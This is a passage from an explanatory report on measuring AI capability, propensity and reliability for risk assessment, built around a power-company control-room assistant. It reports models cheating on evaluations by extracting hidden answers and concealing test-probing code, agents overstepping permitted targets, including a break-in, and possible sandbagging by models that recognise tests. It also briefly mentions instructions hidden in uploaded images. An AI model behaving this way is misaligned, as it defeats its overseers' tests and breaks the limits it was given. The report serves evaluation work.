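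One complete takeover in the ten attempts would have been enough to prove that the ability exists. For an attacker, the remaining uncertainty is mainly about how many attempts a takeover would need. The average would be about 15 at a 7% success rate and between one and two at 65%. A real attacker might not get 15 attempts, because a failed attack on a real company may warn its defenders. AISI's simulation had no penalty for setting off security alerts.

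The interval also doesn't account for differences between networks. It covers only chance variation across ten attempts on one network, and it assumes those attempts are independent. Another hundred attempts on "The Last Ones" would narrow the interval without showing how the model would do on a network with a different layout.

AISI deals with this problem better in its suite of shorter cyber tasks, where it has enough tasks to resample. It draws tasks and attempts at random from its results, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates reflects both the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts. But only six tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more, so the uncertainty remains large for long tasks.

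### What zero successes leave open

Now suppose that testers run a model ten times on a network and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. This is a one-sided 95% limit, which is appropriate because the assessor only needs to know how high the rate might be. The limit falls to about 10% after 30 failures and about 3% after 100, but getting it below 1% takes 299. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 attempts could use almost 30 billion tokens, which helps explain why testers rarely make so many.

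The gap matters most for rare successes. A model that writes working attack code in 2% of attempts, like the one in the earlier invented example, would fail all ten attempts in 82% of such tests. A developer who then wrote that the model "cannot" produce the code would be wrong. An accurate entry would read "no successes in 10 attempts; rates up to 26% remain possible".

A small number of successful trials is equally weak evidence of reliability. If the control-room assistant gives ten correct proposals out of ten, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%.

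### METR's time horizon

A network test measures success at one job, while METR's time horizon relates success at many jobs to how long each one takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

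METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
2. It runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
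3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies, so the step from one minute to two counts as much as the step from one hour to two. In its simplest form the curve is

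*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. A task of length *h* makes the fraction one half. The larger *b* is, the faster success falls away as tasks get longer.

METR times people who, like new contractors, start each task without background knowledge. It therefore thinks its times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need for similar work. If an engineer who knows the power company's software can fix a fault in 20 minutes, METR's method might record the same job as taking an hour or more.

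A 50% success rate also does not show how the successes are spread across tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who needs only one success could hope to get it on about two-thirds of these tasks, while someone who needs the model to be right every time could rely on it for only about one-third.

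### From the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon

Two points on the curve are enough to calculate its slope. METR's December 2025 result for Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR obtained both figures on its original task suite, which it replaced the following month.

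At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1. Rearranging the formula gives odds of (*h*/*t*)^*b*, and 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes, so

(289/27)^*b* = 4

*b* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With this slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. To find the 99% horizon, set the odds to 99 to 1:

*t* = 289 / 99^(1/0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes

That is about seven seconds. The table gives the steps in between.

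| Chance of success | Odds of success | Task length for a person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | About 7 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | About 2 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | About 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last three figures are extrapolated from the curve to levels of reliability that METR's tests cannot check. An assessment should not record them, particularly the seven seconds, as facts about Claude Opus 4.5. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could change the result.

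The result also depends heavily on the 50% estimate, which had an upper limit of more than 20 hours. If the 50% horizon were 20 hours and the 80% horizon still 27 minutes, the same arithmetic would put the 99% horizon at a quarter of a second. METR thinks the high upper limit is probably noise, but the calculation shows how unstable estimates at high success rates are.

If this extrapolation holds, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would still fail about one in eight control-room jobs that take an engineer ten minutes, so the company would have to test those jobs directly, many times.

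### The newest horizons

A time horizon should be recorded with its date and the version of the task suite, because estimates get revised. When METR (2026) moved to a new suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The estimates changed somewhat, but most stayed within the earlier margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

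As models solved more of the hardest tasks, METR had trouble finding their limits. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50% success, but with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. For 80% success, METR's chart put that early version at tasks about four hours long, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam).

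METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure presumably refers to 50% success, like METR's earlier headline numbers. Because the figure is second-hand, an assessor should check it against METR's own results before using it.

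For the update, METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon in software therefore does not imply one in other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already noted that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

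Figures from inside AI companies are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. From such data, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

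Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are wrong about the real world. This is slightly overstated, since METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its human times assume no background knowledge. He acknowledges METR's estimate that human times differ by up to a factor of ten, but argues that the difference is now larger. Even if he is only roughly right, the power company should not treat a published software horizon as a forecast for its control room.

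### Success on every attempt

For harm by error, an assessor can measure how often a system succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives an example from a test in which models answer questions using real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

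That figure is compatible with very different average scores. If the model got the remaining 37.5% of questions wrong all five times, its average would also be 62.5%. If it got each of them right four times out of five, its average would be 92.5%. A user who asks each question once would notice the difference.

The power company could test its assistant the same way, by presenting each alarm pattern five times with small changes in wording or order. The company would learn which kinds of alarm the assistant handled correctly all five times and which need an engineer's attention. Because five correct answers don't guarantee a sixth, it would need far more repetitions for any alarm where a mistake could cut power to a hospital.

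For misuse, the corresponding measure is the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in *k* attempts. As *k* grows, this share approaches the model's maximum capability, whereas the share of tasks completed on every attempt can only fall. A developer should therefore report *k* with either figure.

### What a model tends to do

AISI's testers instructed Mythos Preview to attack, so their result shows what the model can do when asked, but not how often it would start an attack by itself. Propensity is what a model tends to do in a given situation when nobody has asked for that behaviour. It matters most for harmful autonomous action, where the damage depends on both the model's ability and its tendency to act.

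For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured a model's propensity to go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The test, which OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, gives the model a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

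The 0% result is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra is unable to break into another system. In the same announcement, OpenAI claims that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. As with any 0% result, the assessment should also record the number of attempts.

A propensity entry has most of the same parts as a capability entry, but it describes a situation instead of a task. The assessor should record the model's instructions and permissions, what incentive it had to overstep them, which acts counted as overstepping and whether safeguards were on. For the control room, testers could give the assistant an alarm that it cannot clear with its permitted tools and leave open a route to a forbidden switch. The entry would give the number of attempts in which the assistant used that route. In a separate capability test, testers would tell the assistant to use the switch and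 record whether it succeeded.

The two figures also have different uses. A low propensity gives some reassurance about an assistant that follows the company's instructions, but very little about an attacker, who will ask for the harmful act and may retrain a stolen model until it complies.

### What a system does not know

The assistant that proposes switching steps for a demolished substation has a knowledge limit, meaning that it lacks a fact or subject its users might expect it to know. It can plan switching steps and has no tendency to overstep its permissions. METR's time horizons are a poor guide to knowledge limits because METR's tasks are self-contained and need little background, while control-room work depends on local facts that a general test would never include.

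The assessor should record when the model's training data end, which documents the system can search, when someone last updated them, and which places, equipment or situations they leave out. The entry should also describe what the assistant does when neither its training data nor the documents cover a question. Testers can check this by asking about the rebuilt substation and counting how often the assistant answers correctly, reports that it lacks the information, or gives a confident wrong answer.

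With invented numbers, the entry might read: "The manuals predate the May 2026 rebuild. In 31 of 40 answers about the new layout, the assistant proposed steps for equipment that no longer exists. In the other 9, it said it lacked information." The company could then update the manuals, repeat the 40 questions and block the assistant's switching proposals for that substation until it passes.

Some limits will be hard to measure. For example, the power company may have no realistic way to reproduce a cyberattack during a storm. Barrett and colleagues call for developers to track important risks even if they cannot yet measure them, and one outcome in NIST's voluntary framework is a record of the risks an organisation will not or cannot measure. The control-room file should therefore list the storm scenario as untested, since an engineer who found no mention of it might assume the assistant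 had passed.

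## Where capability measurements mislead

A developer can fill in every part of a capability statement and still report a figure that is too low or too high. An underestimate is more dangerous when the concern is misuse, because an attacker may get more out of the model than the testers did. The power company using the control-room assistant is at greater risk from an overestimate, which may lead it to stop checking work that still needs it.

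Tests usually understate a model's capability or danger when elicitation is weak, the computing budget is small, the model refuses tasks, or it recognises that it is being tested. They usually overstate its capability when answers have leaked, the model cheats, or the tasks are unrealistic. Faulty test items can cause either error.

### Weak elicitation

Sometimes a model fails because of how the testers set up the test. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a forum post about developers' safety testing, complains that companies sometimes withhold tools the model needs. In other tests the model gives up early or puts its answer in the wrong format. An attacker who hit these problems could change the setup and try again.

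Small handicaps can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, consider a test that falls slightly short in nine respects, such as tools and reasoning settings. If each shortfall leaves 95% of the model's performance, the test captures

0.95^9 ≈ 63%

of what the model can do. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the shortfalls are independent. In practice, as they acknowledge, a strength in one part of the setup can make up for a weakness in another.

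A review of academic papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding found that the typical paper used models 10.45 points behind the best available on Epoch AI's capability index. That is more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test, so most of the dates are estimates. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the typical gap was 3.52 points.

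Unreported settings may matter more than old models. Many recent models can reason through a problem at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full papers on such models reported which setting the researchers used. About half of all abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. If the power company finds a paper concluding that AI cannot diagnose grid faults, the researchers may have tested an old model with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot tell how many results would change with a better model or setup.

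Any capability statement needs the version, date and tools, but the assessor should also record the reasoning setting and the prompts. It helps to note how long the testers spent improving the setup and whether they read the failed attempts to find out what went wrong.

### Small computing budgets

A token limit can end an attempt before the model solves the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on its suite of shorter cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had earlier put the longest task in that suite at 12 hours, but the increase is too large to ignore. On the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones", no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

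Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens might therefore give a model enough to diagnose an alarm that would take a person ten minutes, but stop it partway through a day-long attack on the same grid.

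Larger token budgets help more with some kinds of task than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models more tokens than testers usually allow. The table gives the average gain on five benchmarks. Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives the upper figure.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
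|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Work in a computer terminal | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

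The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on software were small partly because budgets were already large. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a different setup might have produced larger gains.

Their scoring rule also let a model submit many answers in one attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This suits an estimate of what an attacker could achieve, but it could overstate how often an engineer can rely on the model's answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

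For misuse, the assessor should record the model's score at several budgets and whether it was still rising at the largest one. If it was, the assessor should label the score a lower bound. For reliable performance, the assessor should record the score at the budget the company will pay for. Both entries should include how many answers the model was allowed, which ones counted, and whether the testers told it when it was wrong.

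### Refusals counted as inability

A model that refuses to write attack code may still be capable of writing it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of methods for testing how well models persuade people, finds no common rule for scoring refusals. Counting a refusal as zero measures how the model performs as deployed, while excluding refusals measures how well it performs when it is willing to do the task.

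Two security benchmarks score refusals differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused attempts at cyber tasks as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which covers biological risks, leaves refused attempts out of the pass rate. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests for attack code, succeeds at 30 and fails at 30, its success rate is 30% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

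Even the 50% may not represent the model's maximum capability. It is too high if the model refuses mainly the hardest requests, because the remaining 60 are then easier than the full set, and too low if the model refuses mainly requests it could have carried out well. *BioSecBench-Refusal* also reports that refusals varied between runs, so someone who is refused might get an answer by asking again.

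Testing a version of the model that does not refuse makes capability estimates much less uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Testing the unrestricted version better shows what a thief could do with stolen weights.

The entry should therefore give the number of refusals, the success rate with and without them, and the version tested. It should also separate the model's own refusals from requests that a provider's filter blocked, since a stolen copy of the model would not have the filter.

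### Tests that the model recognises

A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the test. It may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. Either would make the model look less dangerous than it is. A model could also look more dangerous than it is if it acts recklessly because it detects that nothing real is at stake.

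*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models examined could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. Within each of three commercial families, the newest model was the best at it. The paper also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the developer's published account of how it tested the model), which reported that the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such figures are minimums, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

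None of this proves that the models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues measured whether a model could recognise a test when asked, and left open whether it would do so unprompted or act on it. But the possibility that it would weakens any reassuring test result. If the control-room assistant leaves a forbidden switch alone in every test, the power company would want to know whether the assistant recognised that it was being tested.

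METR faced a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt. METR found this partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting a model's awareness of a test alongside the test result. The assessor should record how often the model mentioned being tested, whether it behaved differently in those attempts, and how closely the test resembled real use. Once the system is in use, the company can add how the system's behaviour compares with that in the tests. If nobody measured awareness, the assessor should say so in the entry.

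### Faulty test items and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. The model reads a description of a fault and repairs the code, and hidden automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers widely used it to measure progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Its audit found one problem that lowers scores and another that raises them.

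Some tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a new function with a particular name. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

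That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge and the rest were sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests might have caused most of the remaining failures.

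The other 362 problems may have different faults, such as tests that accept wrong repairs. An audit of failures is unlikely to find these, because models pass such tests and the problems never look difficult. These faults would make scores too high, and OpenAI's figures don't measure how common they are.

The second problem is that answers leak into training data, because the repairs are public and developers train models on public code. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning contained information about that parameter from the project's release notes.

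OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how many points this added. An assessor therefore cannot correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the older set "Flawed" and says it runs only 484 of the problems, so two scores under the same name may cover different problems.

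The power company could make the same mistake by testing its assistant on published reports of past blackouts. The model may have been trained on the engineers' conclusions, so it could produce a correct diagnosis from memory. Unpublished incidents from the company's own logs would make a better test, as long as they aren't in the documents the assistant can search.

For any test set, the assessor should record its version, the date its items became public, the model's training data cutoff, and the results of any check for leaked answers. The assessor should also record how many items people reviewed for faults and how they chose those items. Otherwise, a reader may mistake a fault rate among the reviewed items, such as 59.4%, for the rate across the whole set.

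### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. It also hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

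The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts represent the discarded ones |
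| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Reaching the answer by any route shows the ability being tested |

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated rests on a doubtful assumption. A model may cheat at a task it could have done honestly because the shortcut was easier, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to days of software engineering. Discarding the attempts is not neutral either, since it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

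The 11.3-hour and 71-hour results also depend on METR catching the cheating. Undetected cheating counts as a success under either rule, so the true figure could be lower than 11.3 hours.

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared that the model was not far beyond its leading rivals in software and research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

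An assessor cannot predict how much a model will cheat from its general ability. In one of its evaluations, AISI found that cheating varied widely between models and did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI attributes much of the variation to differences in training. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often models cheat.

Cheating is also evidence about other risks. Breaking into a test environment requires some of the skills an attacker needs, and doing it against instructions shows a propensity to overstep limits. Some of the cheating AISI observed involved attacks on systems that were not the target of the test.

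In the control room, the assistant might silence an alarm by raising the level that triggers it. A test that checked only whether the alarm had stopped would record a success, even though the fault remained on the line. The testers would need to check the grid as well as the alarm screen.

The assessor should record what counted as cheating, what the instructions prohibited, how the testers looked for violations and how many they found. The assessor should also report the result under all three scoring rules and describe what the model did in the cheating attempts. If the three figures differ as much as they do for GPT-5.6 Sol, the assessor should not present any one of them as the model's capability.

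### Test scores and help in a laboratory

A model can answer test questions correctly but be of little help to a person doing the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, warned that models may behave differently in real-world conditions than in tests. Researchers have since checked this unusually directly in biology. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory methods, which raised fears that they could help beginners do dangerous work.

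*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and leading language models, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of these tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core sequence of tasks.

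Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed much higher rates, about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

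After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined results across the tasks and estimated that the models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction, no effect and a substantial benefit. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

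The models ran without their safety classifiers, so safety filters do not explain the modest results. Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests favour the models because experts write the questions in precise terms. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. Some techniques may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

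The trial is good evidence that a high score on a biology test can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. It does not establish that the models gave no help, and it did not test people with more training. The models dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial. Newer models could help more, as could tools built around them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, so a developer should not cite 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that a later model is safe.

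The control-room assistant could fall short in the same way. It might diagnose nearly every fault in a written test, where each question includes all the relevant readings, but help less when a tired engineer types in only half the readings. The company could check this by having some shifts work through simulated faults with the assistant and others without it.

For a study of how much a model helps its users, the assessor should record the model versions and dates, the users' experience and training, what the comparison group had access to, and the difference in results between the groups with its uncertainty interval. If only a test score exists, the assessor should state that nobody has measured how much the model helps in practice.

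## Structure: the model and the system built around it

Because capability is hard to test well, regulators also rely on facts that are easier to measure, such as a model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. The 2023 bill's three-part description puts these facts under "structure", along with the software, tools and data around the model. These details help an assessor decide which tests to run and where faults might enter, but they rarely show what the system can do or how often it will fail.

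Mistral Large 4 is one example. The French company Mistral offered this language model in preview on 6 October 2026 and published its weights on 29 October, so the power company could download the model and build its control-room assistant on it.

### Architecture and size

A model's size is its number of parameters (for most purposes, its weights). In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token. Mistral Large 4 instead has a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which a router picks a few of many sub-networks ("experts") for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts and uses four of them, plus one shared expert, at each step.

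Such a model has both a total parameter count and an active one, which covers only the parameters that process any given token. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. When Mistral launched the preview, it gave the active count as 49 billion. Developers can count active parameters in different ways, for example with or without the part of the model that processes images, so an assessor should note what the count includes.

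The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and so roughly who could run a copy. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral planned compressed versions that would run on four to eight high-end GPUs. A well-funded criminal group could obtain that many, but a hobbyist with a laptop could not run the model. The number of active parameters affects the cost of each answer, and therefore how many attempts an attacker can afford.

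Neither number is a good guide to ability. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares seven models by size and by score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure that combines several tests.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 46 |
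| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 49 to 52 billion | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 36 |

Kimi K3 is by far the largest of the seven models and ranks third. GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Mistral Large 4 with less than a third of the total parameters. Size probably still matters when other things are equal, since GLM-5.3 scores higher than the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, but models from different developers rarely differ only in size.

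The architecture also limits how much text the model can take in at once. For Mistral Large 4, the limit is a million tokens. An assessor could conclude from this that a large set of operating manuals will fit, but would have to test whether the assistant finds the right page among them. An "expert" is only a sub-network, and nobody should assume that one expert holds the model's knowledge of chemistry and another its knowledge of power grids.

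### Inputs, outputs and training data

Mistral Large 4 accepts images and text but produces only text, as Franzen (2026) confirmed with the company for *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral's intended uses include work with technical drawings and aerial photographs. An engineer could therefore show the assistant a wiring diagram, and an attacker could show it a photograph of a substation. Every kind of input is also a route for manipulation, because someone might hide an instruction in an image that an engineer uploads. An assessor can use the list of inputs to decide what to test, but the list doesn't show how well the model reads a diagram or how easily a hidden instruction manipulates it.

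A list of a model's output types can make the model seem safer than it is. A model that produces only text cannot make a fake photograph by itself, but text includes program code and commands to circuit breakers. If a tool carries out what the model writes, the text can cause physical damage.

Under the U.S. Senate bill of 2023, a developer should describe the size and sources of its training data and any copyrighted material or personal information it contains. Copyrighted material and personal information point to legal and privacy risks. The sources give some idea of which subjects the model was trained on. If a developer removed laboratory papers about dangerous viruses before training, the assessor might expect the model to be less help to someone trying to grow one. The assessor would still need to test this, because the model may have learned the same facts from other data, and a search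 tool could supply what the training data lacked.

Broad training data is also weak evidence of reliable performance. Mistral trained the model on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. A grid operator in Poland would still need tests in Polish, with Polish names for equipment. Safeguards against misuse need the same kind of testing, since one that works in English may work less well in a language that testers never tried.

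Developers often disclose little about their data, even when they publish the weights. In April 2026, the European Open Source AI Index (2026), a university project that grades AI models on their openness, found no training code or datasheet (a description of a data set's contents and origin) for Mistral Large 3, the model's predecessor. An assessor should record such gaps, because readers could take a blank entry to mean that there was no problem.

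### Parent models and later training

Developers usually first train a base model to predict text, the expensive stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Mistral published both a base version and an "Instruct" version of Large 3. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* describes the Instruct version as fine-tuned for instructions and stored in a compressed number format. Both versions have the same architecture and 675 billion parameters, but they respond differently to requests for help with an attack.

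Further training can change a model's abilities quickly. Between the preview of Mistral Large 4 and the release of its weights, Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral measured the 28% itself, but Tom's Hardware gives a score of 27% from Artificial Analysis for the preview, so the 28% looks sound. If the power company had assessed the preview and then installed the released version, its record of the model's abilities would have been out of date, even though every structural fact discussed so far would still have been correct.

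The assessor should name the parent model and list each later round of training, with its date, its purpose and who carried it out. Readers can use the parent's name to identify assistants from competing vendors that could share a blind spot because they are built on the same model.

The parent model's name does not show which of its safeguards still work after fine-tuning. Mistral reports that the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. A power company that fine-tuned the weights on its own fault logs would have to repeat the test instead of relying on that figure, because fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken refusals.

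### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. For pretraining, a common estimate is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from adding two amounts. To predict the next token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, such as relating each token to earlier ones, which grow with the length of the text.

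Mistral's announcements do not give a token count for Mistral Large 4. With an assumed 20 trillion tokens and the 49 billion active parameters announced at launch, the estimate is

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 operations

The most likely mistake is using the total number of parameters, which makes the result 21 times too large. The table compares the results with the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and the usual US threshold of 10^26.

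| Parameters in the formula | Estimated compute | EU threshold (10^25) | US threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion active | 5.9 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 52 billion active | 6.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 1.05 trillion total (wrong) | 1.26 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

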